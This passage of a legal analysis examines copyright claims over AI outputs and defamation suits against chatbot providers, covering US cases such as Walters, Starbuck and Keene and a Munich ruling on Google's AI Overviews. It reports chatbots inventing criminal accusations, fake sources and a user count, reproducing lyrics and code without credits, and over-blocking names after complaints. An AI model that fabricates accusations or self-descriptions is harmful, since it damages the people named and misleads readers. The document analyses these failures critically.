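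The direct copying claim can survive whatever happens to that motion, and a related case suggests that judges are willing to hear such claims. In May 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the studios' suit against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that the judge found it plausible that near-perfect likenesses of the characters amounted to both direct and secondary infringement. The ruling came two months after *Cox*, but the judge was deciding only whether the studios had alleged enough to continue.

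To prove copying, an owner normally shows that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. For a model, access means that the work was in the training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) describes an order of September 29, 2026, that requires Midjourney to copy all the image and video data behind versions 4 to 8 of its models into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers. The owner of a character as famous as Darth Vader can show access without searching the data, but an illustrator with one lawyer might need to search and could not easily do so, even if a judge issued the same order.

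Scale is another difficulty, because outputs vary and each may need its own comparison and analysis of fair use, the American defense for uses such as parody and criticism. The timing of infringement is also disputed. In 1986 Disney persuaded a federal court in the same district that a rival's preparatory material could infringe before the film existed. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* quotes a lawyer, Randall McCarthy, who doubts that an output infringes before the user has finished with it: "It's never been the law that you're guilty of infringement before you're done painting." The 1986 ruling shows that this goes too far. An unfinished private sketch may well be fair use, but the company that sold it has a weaker defense than the person who asked for it.

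### Rulings in Munich and London, and a question for the EU's judges

European courts have said more than American ones about responsibility for outputs. In November 2025 a Munich regional court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rather than the users, because OpenAI had selected the training data and trained and run the models, while the users had only made simple requests. It also held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, because the lyrics could be extracted from them. The European exception for text and data mining, which lets developers copy works to analyze them, did not excuse this copying. OpenAI could appeal the judgment.

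Tarrant would do well in front of those judges. She could argue that both the chatbot's answer and the model behind it infringe, which would give her a basis for demanding a change to the model as well as a filter.

A week earlier the High Court in London had decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about outputs during the trial, after Stability had blocked the prompts in question. It also dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Getty still argued that the model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument, finding that the model's weights neither store nor reproduce Getty's photographs. She later allowed Getty to appeal on that point.

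The two judgments rested on different evidence, though lawyers often present them as a direct conflict. The Munich judges had nine texts that the model had output nearly intact, while Getty did not try to show that the weights contained particular photographs. A model can memorize a famous lyric that appears on thousands of web pages and retain nothing recoverable of a stock photograph it processed a few times, so whether a model contains a copy may vary from work to work.

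On responsibility for outputs, the London court was closer to the Munich court than the headlines suggested. Getty won a narrow trademark claim because some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced pictures with distorted Getty or iStock watermarks. Stability argued that the user was responsible because they wrote the prompt, but Smith disagreed because the user had no control over the training data that put watermarks in the pictures. Her reasoning concerned trademarks and doesn't bind a British judge deciding who made a copyright copy, but such a judge could easily apply it.

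In 2025 a Hungarian court referred Like Company v Google to the EU Court of Justice, whose answers bind national courts throughout the Union. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, had sued Google after its chatbot summarized an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The Hungarian court asked whether the provider reproduces a press article when a user's instruction matches or refers to the article and the chatbot then displays part of it. It also asked whether showing such text communicates it to the public and whether training counts as copying. The publisher's case is harder than the lyrics case against OpenAI, because European press publishers have no exclusive right over very short extracts or bare facts, and a summary may contain little else.

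### The claim for missing credits

American claimants have also brought claims under section 1202 of the copyright statute, which forbids anyone to intentionally remove or alter copyright management information, such as the author's name, the copyright notice and the license terms. These claims appeal to people whose work has turned up in a model because damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation and most courts don't require the claimant to have registered a copyright.

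The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), which concerns Copilot, a tool GitHub and OpenAI developed together. Several anonymous programmers had published code on GitHub under open-source licenses, which commonly let anyone reuse the code if they keep the author's name and copyright notice with it. The programmers' complaint gave examples of Copilot producing "essentially verbatim" copies of their code without the name or notice. The defendants, who included Microsoft, replied that Copilot had removed nothing.

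Judge Miller, writing for the court on September 16, 2026, found that the programmers had standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. He ruled against them because, by their own account, Copilot created new works that never had the notices, rather than removing notices from existing copies of their work. The court did not decide whether a second theory, that the companies stripped the notices from the code before or during training, could succeed, because the programmers had forfeited it. Two claims for breach of contract remain in the lower court.

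The ruling gives meaning to the word "remove". Without that limit, a programmer who rewrote a colleague's function from memory and forgot the credit might owe thousands of dollars even if the rewrite infringed nothing. *Doe v. Github* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting GitHub, argues that the statute imposes no general duty to add credits to similar work. The phrase "new works" fits how Copilot operates, since it composes code piece by piece, but it is an odd description of verbatim copies. A reader comparing the two files would see the same code with the credit missing. Miller left some room for such cases, since similarity between two works can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice.

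A claimant who proves removal must also show that the defendant did it knowingly, and knew or had reason to know it would facilitate infringement. Before the *GitHub* ruling, Sterne Kessler found that judges also disagreed about standing. Two New York judges reached opposite results in similar suits against OpenAI. Judge McMahon dismissed the news site Raw Story's case because nobody had shown ChatGPT repeating its articles, and she thought the chance of it remote. Judge Rakoff let *The Intercept* proceed because he considered losing the credit itself an injury to the owner's property. Some claims about training survived where the publisher described in detail how the defendant had stripped the information. However, Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that in August 2026 a California judge dismissed a 3D artist's claim of that kind against Meta, with permission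 to try again.

The day after the *GitHub* opinion, Anthropic cited it against the publishers' Section 1202 claim in their lyrics case, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). If a chatbot prints Tarrant's verses without her name, she will probably lose a Section 1202 claim in the western states unless she can show that somebody deleted her name from a copy. The ruling does not affect her ordinary claim that the verses are an unauthorized copy, which is the better claim.

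### A safe harbor for AI providers

Section 512 fits generated material poorly, so Lin and Guan propose what they call an AI harbour. Like the 1998 law, it would grant immunity in return for precautions, but data suppliers, model developers and the companies that deploy models would each have their own duties. The immunity would also be graduated. They suggest that the EU, Britain and Hong Kong could adapt the design too.

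The division by role is the most useful part, because only the developer can change what went into training, and often only the deployer sees the outputs and can filter them. A small company that rents a model for its customer service desk should not have to be responsible for a songbook in the training data, but it could reasonably pass complaints on to the developer. The Anthropic agreement shows that a company can run a reporting procedure for outputs when there are few copyright owners and the lyrics are on file.

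One objection to an AI safe harbor is that it would protect a company from liability for its own copying, while the 1998 safe harbor protected companies from liability for other people's copying. Tarrant could reasonably ask why a business that sells her verses should escape damages for every copy it made before she complained. The company could answer that it didn't choose to copy her in particular and can't foresee each output. But manufacturers can't foresee each defective item either, and they usually pay for the injuries those items cause.

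*Cox* also makes immunity less valuable to providers, who had more reason to fear contributory liability when Lin and Guan published in 2025. A provider will now accept burdensome duties in exchange for immunity only if it expects judges to treat it as the direct copier, which will largely depend on the result in cases like Midjourney's. If the studios win on that point, Congress could offer immunity in return for the duties; otherwise, it would have to impose them outright.

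The most serious objection is overblocking. A mistaken notice to a website removes one page, and the person who posted it finds out, but a mistaken notice to an AI provider could suppress a phrase, a character type or a style of melody in millions of answers without users knowing what was missing. Owners have an incentive to describe their works broadly, and a provider that wants to keep its immunity has little reason to contest their notices. The criticisms Lin and Guan consider include fair use and the administrative burden. European law contains a partial model, in which platforms that must try to keep unlicensed works off their services must also allow quotation and parody, though users there have still complained about filters.

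These risks are manageable if the duty to block stays narrow. A legislature could limit it to registered works and near-verbatim copies, which software can identify fairly reliably, and leave disputes over characters and style to judges. It could also require providers to publish the list of blocked works so that outsiders can challenge an entry. Tarrant could then keep her verses out of the chatbot's answers by filing a single form. A comedian who wanted help with a parody of them would also need a way to object, because the present counter-notice does not help when a filter blocks a parody before it is generated.

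## Defamation by a chatbot in United States law

A provider can detect copied song lyrics by comparing each answer with the stored lyrics. It cannot detect a false accusation this way, because the model generates new wording each time, and the victim usually learns of the accusation by chance. American judges have so far applied the ordinary elements of defamation to such accusations: a false statement of fact, publication, fault and harm. Four lawsuits show how those elements apply when no person wrote the statement.

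| Case | Falsehood alleged | Plaintiff | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | He embezzled from a gun-rights group | Radio host, a public figure | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, Minnesota | The state attorney general sued the company | Solar company and four officers, probably private figures | Federal court returned the case to state court, January 2026 |
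| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware | Sexual assault, criminal convictions and more | Activist, a public figure | Judge refused to dismiss, July 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google*, federal court in Illinois | He is serving a life sentence for murder | Author, a limited public figure | Judge let most of the claim proceed, September 2026; new complaint, October 2026 |

*Walters* is the only one of these cases that a judge has decided on evidence, and the law firm Haynes Boone singled it out in *Defamation in the AI Age* as the case that had provided some answers. The Delaware and Illinois rulings came on motions to dismiss, which defendants file before either side has gathered evidence. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. Mark Walters also got past this stage when Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss his case in January 2024,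 as Brown and Hummel reported in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (2024). She ruled against him sixteen months later, after discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents and testimony.

The Delaware ruling decides the least. Delaware judges ask only whether the plaintiff's success is possible, while federal judges ask whether it is plausible. The Hoover Institution, in discussing the case, called Delaware's rules "unusually permissive". Google also assumed, for its motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams took no position on whether such claims are viable in principle. Robby Starbuck can now look for evidence, but the court did not hold that chatbots can commit libel. James Keene's claim passed the stricter federal test, which is slightly better evidence that it is sound.

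### Would a reader take it as fact?

Defamation covers only words that a reasonable reader would take as a statement of fact. The author's intention hardly matters to that question, so the lack of an author does little to weaken the plaintiff's case on this point. The evidence is the text, the page around it and what the reader already knew.

In *Walters*, the reader was Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news site. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarized the passages he pasted in. When he supplied a link instead, it replied that it could not open links, then produced a summary that described a complaint accusing Walters of embezzling from the foundation. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl had a copy of the real complaint,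 established within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, and published nothing.

Cason held that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as "actual facts". Riehl had received fictional answers from ChatGPT before, had accepted terms that mentioned incorrect output, and had seen several warnings. The ruling's reasoning fits a wary professional who had the true document, but applies much less clearly to other readers.

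Google tried to extend this reasoning to search engine users. According to Mealey's' *Google* (2026), it argued in a brief of January 12, 2026, that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews conveyed facts, given the disclaimers. The plaintiff, Keene, pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and earned a pardon by helping the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer, Larry Hall. Keene's memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May and June 2025, AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole, in one version for murdering three women. Three of the four statements appeared in response to searches for his net worth. The system had probably attributed Hall's life sentence to Keene.

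Judge Thomas Durkin rejected Google's argument for the time being. Eugene Volokh's post *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (Reason, 2026) quotes much of the ruling. Durkin could not assume that a disclaimer had appeared, because Keene's lawyer had run test searches and seen none. More importantly, he distinguished a person who asks a chatbot to draft something from a person who types a question into Google, who "is seeking factual information, not AI work product". Each Overview cited and linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statement. Google argued that users could have checked the page, but Durkin thought a citation makes readers less likely to check. He let the claims over three of the four statements proceed, but not the claim over the statement that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", which is close to the truth.

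Durkin's distinction is sound, but it may not last, since people increasingly ask chatbots the questions they used to type into search engines. The law firm Benesch notes that chatbots often present false accusations in an authoritative form, such as a biography or a direct answer. A general warning also probably should not defeat a claim, even if every user saw it. American judges have long held people liable for repeating a damaging rumor even when they labeled it a rumor, and Volokh applied that reasoning to chatbots in his 2023 article *Large Libel Models?*. A reader who sees "may include mistakes" under a precise, sourced sentence will reasonably think that the sentence is probably right. A warning about the particular claim, for example that the system found no record of the conviction, deserves more weight. Providers would have little reason to add such warnings if judges ignored all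 warnings.

Some plaintiffs allege that a chatbot distorted true facts rather than inventing false ones. Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) reported two such suits in June. They may be harder to win, because the defendant can argue that the gist was accurate. An image can also convey a false statement. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a woman sued xAI on behalf of a class in January 2026, alleging that its chatbot Grok had made sexualized images from her photographs that gave a false impression of her.

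### Who else saw it

Publication requires only that someone other than the plaintiff read the statement, and judges presume this when a newspaper prints an article. A chatbot sends its answer to one user, who is normally a stranger to the person it describes. Walters could identify Riehl as a reader, and Keene can identify relatives and friends who saw the Overviews.

Starbuck, who campaigns against corporate diversity programs, had less evidence. He sued Google in October 2025, after settling a similar claim against Meta. The 22 outputs he cited date from August 14 to October 17, 2025, and falsely linked him to sexual assaults, the January 6 riot at the Capitol and a shooting. Google did not argue that any of the outputs was true. Two people had approached him about such answers, but he did not name them. His evidence of a wider audience was a chatbot output saying that false information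 about him had gone to 2,843,917 unique users.

Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constant lying. Adams replied that she could ignore the system's user count only by assuming it never told the truth, and she couldn't make assumptions in Google's favor. She considered it possible that the system tracked its users, had counted them correctly and wasn't just responding to manipulation by Starbuck. She inferred that some of those users had received the 22 outputs. She acknowledged that Starbuck might struggle to prove this later, and his lawyer conceded that they would need the two strangers' names and testimony.

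The chatbot's count of how many people received the false accusations will probably be worthless at trial. A chatbot has no access to that information unless its operator connects it to usage records, which companies rarely do for a public product. When asked for a figure, the model can generate one that looks exact in the same way that it generated the accusations. Google's engineers can find out how many people saw each answer, and Starbuck can now demand the company's records.

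Without such records, a plaintiff is in a weak position. Suppose people ask a chatbot about Dora Tarrant 50,000 times in a month, and 2 percent of the answers, about 1,000, include a fraud conviction that does not exist. A friend who saw one tells Tarrant, and she asks the chatbot the same question 20 times in separate conversations. The chance that none of the 20 answers includes the conviction is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67 percent, so she has only about a 33 percent chance of seeing the falsehood even once. She would need 35 attempts for an even chance and 149 for a 95 percent chance.

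If she did see it once in 20 attempts, she would still know little about its reach, because that result is statistically consistent with a true rate of about 0.1 to 25 percent, or roughly 60 to 12,000 readers. Her own attempts aren't publication, because nobody else read the answers, so her friend's screenshot is better evidence than all her tests. Hiring an investigator to ask the question may not help, since many judges hold that a plaintiff who solicits a statement in order to sue over it has consented to it.

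If the provider has kept the chatbot's answers, it can spend an afternoon searching those that mention Tarrant for words such as "fraud" and "convicted". Tarrant should write early to ask the provider to preserve them, but she cannot compel a search until she survives a motion to dismiss. The best justification for Adams's lenience is that a strict rule would require plaintiffs to plead facts that only the defendant has. Google had cited decisions urging judges to dispose of weak defamation suits early to protect speech, and that concern is real when millions of people could find something false about themselves in a chatbot's answers. But Adams found no Delaware precedent that set a higher standard for defamation suits. A judge could reduce the cost of a suit by ordering the log search first and postponing everything else.

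### Fault without an author

Private plaintiffs usually need to prove only negligence. Test results, error rates and records of how staff handled complaints are relevant evidence. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a product it knew could invent facts. Judge Cason rejected this argument because it would make a provider liable for every false output, however careful the provider had been. OpenAI had presented evidence of its efforts to reduce errors and warn users, and Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently.

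Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a more specific complaint. A Google AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. According to Volokh's summary of the complaint in Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, none of the pages Google cited reported such a lawsuit. If Wolf River can show that Google could have checked automatically whether a cited page supported an accusation, it will have the kind of evidence Walters lacked. Google could answer that the checking software also makes mistakes, but a jury can weigh that against the seriousness of accusing a named business of fraud.

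Public figures must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities. The Supreme Court established the actual malice rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement with factual errors that stories in its own files contradicted. The justices held that the files did not prove the *Times* knew of the errors, because the plaintiff had to show that the people responsible for the advertisement knew. The same reasoning applies to Keene's case. Google's system linked to an accurate page about him, but that does not prove that anyone at Google knew the output was false.

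The law has not settled who counts as responsible for a chatbot's output. It could be the engineers who trained the model, the managers who approved its release or the staff who handle complaints. In *Starbuck*, Google argued that letters to its lawyers had not reached the right people. Adams found almost no case law on how the rule applies to AI and noted that running such tools takes a team, so she declined to rule out the legal department at this stage. Reading *Sullivan* literally could make malice impossible to prove, since large companies divide the work so finely that no employee both knows of a falsehood and controls the output. But a judge who added together what different employees knew would be abandoning the rule. The workable middle course is to look for people who had the information and could get something done about it, even if they needed colleagues' help.

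Starbuck's boldest evidence is another of the chatbot's statements about itself, its claim that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google executives disliked. Adams would not discount the possibility that the system could review its own programming and had described it accurately, which would mean that Google had set out to harm Starbuck. She called the theory "sensational". Calvert (2026) repeats the word in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, which discusses what happens when a chatbot appears to reveal its maker's wrongdoing.

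Discovery is unlikely to confirm the theory through the chatbot's own statements. A model generates answers about its own design much as it generates any other answer, and it has no record of why its engineers made their choices. It can sometimes repeat the standing instructions a company puts before each conversation, and an instruction to disparage Starbuck would be very strong evidence. But Google would have to hand over those instructions in discovery, and the chatbot's description would add nothing to them. Users can also lead a chatbot into a confession, as Google suggests happened here. Its spokesman Castañeda said much the same when Starbuck sued, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

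Adams also mentioned the allegation that the system invented its sources, because judges have treated fabrication as a sign of malice. That inference is sound for a reporter, who must know that the article he cites does not exist, but a model's false citation is not evidence of what any employee knew. Showing that the company knew its model made mistakes in general does not help a plaintiff either. Walters tried that and lost, because nobody at OpenAI had any way of knowing that the answer Riehl received would probably be false.

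Warnings to the company are much better evidence. Starbuck complained on X in December 2023 about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, and tagged its chief executive. Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee, contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He is not suing over Bard's statements, but Adams let him use the episode, partly because Google had combined Bard with its successor, Gemini. Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and the first output he is suing over appeared on August 14.

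Adams never saw the letters, because neither side filed them, but she held that they might have identified the same 22 statements and reached people who could act and did nothing. It is very hard to imagine that the letters covered all 22, because the last output, about the shooting, appeared two months after the second letter. Starbuck could have warned Google about it only if the system had already produced the same story. At trial he would do better to concentrate on whichever accusations the letters described.

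### Harm

Walters admitted in testimony that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking damages. He argued that the law should presume damage because ChatGPT had accused him of a crime. Cason held that his admission defeated the presumption, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains. Walters could not get punitive damages either, because Georgia requires the plaintiff to ask for a correction first and he never did.

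Delaware presumes harm from some kinds of accusation, but Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not. Tennessee plaintiffs can, however, rely on humiliation or emotional distress instead of financial loss. Starbuck alleged that he feared attacks on his family and that the FBI was investigating death threats against him. Adams found these allegations sufficient under both states' laws and did not choose between them. Starbuck will still have to show that the outputs caused his fear, which is difficult because he had enemies before any chatbot described him.

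Wolf River has the clearest link between a false statement and lost business. Customers allegedly cancelled contracts after the statement appeared, and the company wants more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel. A customer who testifies that she cancelled because of the statement proves both publication and harm, and her testimony also suggests that a reasonable reader took the statement as fact. Most lost business has no such witness, because people who read that a contractor is a fraud call another one.

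The sums in these complaints are a poor guide to what a jury might award. Keene's new complaint lists $2,500,000 on its first page and "$250.000.000" later, with no explanation (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026). When Starbuck sued in October 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. The rulings in his case and Keene's have only allowed the claims to continue.

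### Notice and the duty to block

Volokh's *Large Libel Models?* argues that a chatbot provider publishes a falsehood knowingly or recklessly if it has notice that its system is producing that particular falsehood and could take reasonable steps to block it but does not. A newspaper usually learns of an error after printing it, too late to prove malice about that edition, but a chatbot provider publishes again whenever somebody asks, so its staff can learn of an error before the system repeats it. The notice also identifies people at the company who knew, as *Sullivan* requires.

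Keene's case comes closest to testing the argument. He complained on May 27 and May 31, 2025, and again after June 27, and he alleges that Google apologized each time and blamed an error by its AI. According to Bot Mutiny, his new complaint alleges that on June 15, 2026, an Overview repeated the statement he had reported a year earlier, that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. Google will presumably answer that whoever apologized did not control the Overviews. That answer would be more convincing if Google had no way to pass his complaints on to the people who did.

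A complaint alone doesn't prove that the company knew the output was false. Guilty people also deny accusations, and American judges do not expect publishers to believe every denial. A good notice therefore quotes the output, gives the date and the question, and attaches evidence. Tarrant could send a certificate from the court that supposedly convicted her, stating that it has no such case. An employee who read the certificate and let the answers continue would know they were false.

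Rewording is the most obvious practical difficulty. If the provider blocks "convicted of fraud", the model may write that Tarrant "served time for swindling investors". Blocking exact phrases would be nearly useless, but the provider can have a second program check each answer about her and block any that mentions a criminal conviction. Legal notice can likewise cover rewordings, because employees who know that Tarrant has no convictions also know that the reworded sentence is false. They do not know whether she mistreated a nanny, so that accusation would need a new notice. Keene's new complaint is a harder case. The later Overviews described him as a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He says he never sold guns and was no kingpin, but he did plead guilty to a drug conspiracy, and an apology about the life sentence does not prove that anyone knew these phrases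 were false.

A provider may correct one model and later release another that makes the same mistake, after the employees who handled the complaint have left. Sonnenberg's resignation shows how easily a company can lose what one person knew. A filter outside the model can survive the update if the company keeps a register of accepted complaints and tests each new model against it. A company without a register may truthfully say that nobody remembered the complaint, which is a defense to actual malice under *Sullivan*. Judges could prevent this defense by treating a decision not to keep records as reckless. For a private plaintiff, the missing register is straightforward evidence of negligence.

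Over-blocking is the objection that should worry free-speech lawyers most. A provider's safest response to a complaint is to stop its chatbot from discussing the complainant at all, and something like this has already happened. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to sexual harassment. The block also affected everyone else with those names. A filter that stopped every mention of Keene in prison would suppress the plot of his own memoir. A politician with a real conviction could send a confident letter without any evidence, and a provider that wanted to avoid trouble might comply.

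The actual malice rule limits this danger because a provider that investigates a complaint and honestly disbelieves it is not liable to a public figure. Unlike German law, American law also doesn't let courts order a company to stop without proof of fault. But providers still have an incentive to delete, because people rarely notice when their history vanishes from a chatbot's answers, and readers deprived of that information can't sue. Volokh's rule would work best if notices covered only specific accusations that a document can disprove, such as a conviction, a lawsuit or a professional ban. Disputes over how a chatbot characterized a real event would then go to a judge before the provider blocked anything.

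Even a successful notice may leave the victim without compensation. Suppose the provider accepts Tarrant's certificate and installs a filter that stops nine false answers in ten. The share of answers that are false falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, so the next 50,000 answers contain about 100 false ones. If she tests the chatbot 20 times, she has a 4 percent chance of seeing a false answer, so she would very likely conclude the problem was over. If she did find one, she would probably still lose a lawsuit, because employees who believed their filter worked were not reckless. If the false answers named her accountant instead, he could argue that a competent company would have measured how many the filter missed.

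## False statements by AI systems in German, EU and Commonwealth law

German courts can order a company to stop repeating a false statement even if no one there knew it was false. If Dora Tarrant lived in Munich and a chatbot accused her of fraud, she could seek such an order without finding the employee who read her letter. She would have to show that the answer appeared, that it damages her and that the provider is responsible for it. Most of the argument would be about the provider's responsibility.

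### The German claim to make an interferer stop

In German law, the claim for an order to stop a false statement combines two sections of the Civil Code. Section 823 protects certain rights against unlawful injury, and judges count a person's reputation among them. Companies have a narrower version of the same protection. Section 1004 originally let property owners stop other people from interfering with their property, and judges have extended it to reputation. The claimant can get an order against the *Störer*, or interferer, if the interference was unlawful and could happen again, even if the interferer was not at fault. Damages are a separate claim and require at least negligence.

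A direct interferer causes the harm through their own conduct, like the author of a false article. An indirect interferer deliberately contributes to harm that someone else causes, as a forum may when a user posts the article there. The forum's operator is normally liable only after it has failed to deal properly with a complaint. An operator can also become a direct interferer by adopting someone else's words as its own. Judges ask whether a reasonable average user would think that the operator had taken responsibility for the content, and they are reluctant to find that it has.

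In 2024 the regional court in Kiel heard a case about a website that published company information compiled by software. The software had matched an official notice to the wrong company, so the site reported that this company was about to be removed from the commercial register because it had no assets. The court treated the site's operator as a direct interferer, although no employee had written the entry, because the operator had chosen to publish the software's results without checking them.

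### An invented link to a scam

The Munich Regional Court I (*Landgericht*, or LG) reached a similar result for Google's AI Overviews in LG München I (2026), dated May 28. Some reports date the ruling later, including *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026), which gives June 12.

The claimants were a publishing house with twelve imprints and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On January 20, 2026, a Google search for the publisher's name and *Betrugsmasche* (German for "scam") produced an AI Overview. Google's autocomplete had suggested the second word. The Overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as "known for dubious business practices" (Munich Regional Court I, *Final Judgment*, 2026, English translation). It listed features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps and frequent name changes, and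 advised victims on what to do. A search six days later produced a similar text with new accusations, such as billing people for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that never took place.

Both Overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about other companies and did not mention the publishers. Google's system had apparently merged two unrelated stories, much as it seems to have attributed another man's life sentence to James Keene.

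The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google answered the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. On February 10 a search still produced much the same accusations, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The text later changed, and Google's system added a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

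The judges rejected Google's argument that, because an Overview only summarizes other websites, Google was at most an indirect interferer. Google's system had arranged the material under its own headings and in its own words, and the opening "Yes" endorsed an accusation, which a list of links does not do. More importantly, none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the shady companies or accused them of changing names to avoid recognition. The judges attributed the statements to Google because it had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and was the only one able to influence its algorithms. Since the statements were Google's own content, the EU's exemption for hosts didn't apply.

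For a direct interferer, it is enough that their conduct caused the harm in a way that isn't extremely improbable, even if they didn't intend or foresee the particular words. Control over an algorithm is loose, and nobody at Google chose the sentence about the publishers. Probably nobody could have predicted it either, but false summaries are a familiar result of running a generative model.

### Links, warnings and two older rulings

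Google pointed out that readers could use the links to check the sources, and argued that people know not to trust AI blindly. The judges responded with a newspaper rule under which someone defamed on a front page can sue over it even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read no further. German judges apply this rule when the headline makes sense on its own, and they have extended it to website teasers. The Overview also made sense on its own and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if users really had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

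Google also relied on two rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 that court held that a search engine has to act only after specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. It reasoned that the web would be unusable without search engines, that no operator could check every page it lists, and that operators usually have no contact with the pages' authors. The Munich judges found that this reasoning doesn't apply to an Overview, because people can find their way around the web with links alone and Google can check an Overview against the pages it summarizes without contacting anyone.

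The other ruling, from 2013, is closer. Google's autocomplete had combined a businessman's name with "Scientology" and "fraud". The Federal Court of Justice held that Google was in principle responsible for suggestions its own program had composed, but had to act only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich judges reasonably distinguished that case on the ground that an Overview formulates an answer, whereas a suggested search is a question.

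In paragraph 46 the judges consider what would happen if Overviews had the same protection as links. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, because none of them had made the statement. Google would have to act only if the violation was obvious, and many statements are found to be false only after an investigation. A victim of such a statement would have nobody to sue. The rule works for search results because somebody else wrote the page and can be sued over it.

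This argument is a good reason to drop the requirement that the violation be obvious. It is a weaker reason to hold Google liable before anyone has complained, since victims would have a remedy if they could make Google investigate their complaints properly. The judges accepted that Google might be required to check an Overview only after a complaint, but the publishers had complained by email and through the form, and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. An appeal court could therefore accept most of the judges' reasoning and still give Google time to react to a complaint.

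### What the publishers had to prove and what they won

Google had to show that the damaging factual claims were true. It produced customer reviews complaining about unfulfilled subscriptions and unjustified reminders. The judges held that anonymous reviews didn't establish the truth of these claims, and that Google had not shown that its AI had checked them in any way. They accepted emails with copies of the Overviews attached, and a printout of a later results page, as evidence that Google had displayed the Overviews. They didn't ask how many people had seen them, the point on which Robby Starbuck's case in Delaware may fail.

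The publishers lost on two smaller points. The court refused to ban the statement that they worked with a certain debt collector, because that isn't disreputable enough to shift the burden of proof and they had offered no evidence that it was false. It also refused to ban a statement that appeared in neither Overview, because a court can't forbid readers to form an opinion, even one they might have inferred from the Overviews.

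The judges classified "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion, and the German constitution protects even harsh opinions. They gave this one little weight, partly because it rested on a false connection and partly because an algorithm had produced it, so it expressed nobody's conviction. The false connection would have been reason enough. Discounting an opinion because an algorithm produced it is more troubling, because readers have an interest in critical information whoever or whatever wrote it, and the same reasoning would give less weight to an Overview that warned people about a real fraud.

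The order forbids Google to repeat eight accusations about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judges refused to limit the order to Germany. Google had argued that no order was necessary because the text had already changed. The judges rejected this because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the accusations again.

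German courts usually read such orders to cover rewordings with the same core meaning, which helps because AI systems rarely phrase anything the same way twice. But fault matters again at enforcement, because a court can fine Google only if it was at least negligent in letting an accusation reappear. Any fine goes to the state. A company that had tested its filter carefully might not be fined if one false answer in several thousand got through. Still, the publishers got their order a little over four months after the first search, while Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI after nearly two years.

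### The Berlin perfume case

On June 1, four days after the Munich ruling, another German court refused an injunction over the same product in LG Berlin II (2026). The claimant, part of a perfume group, objected to Google naming its brands in answers about *Duftzwillinge* ("scent twins"), which are cheap perfumes that imitate expensive ones. When a user asked for twins of a particular perfume, both the Overview and AI Mode (Google's conversational search) listed sellers of imitations and linked to their sites. The claimant sued under trademark and unfair competition law, not for defamation.

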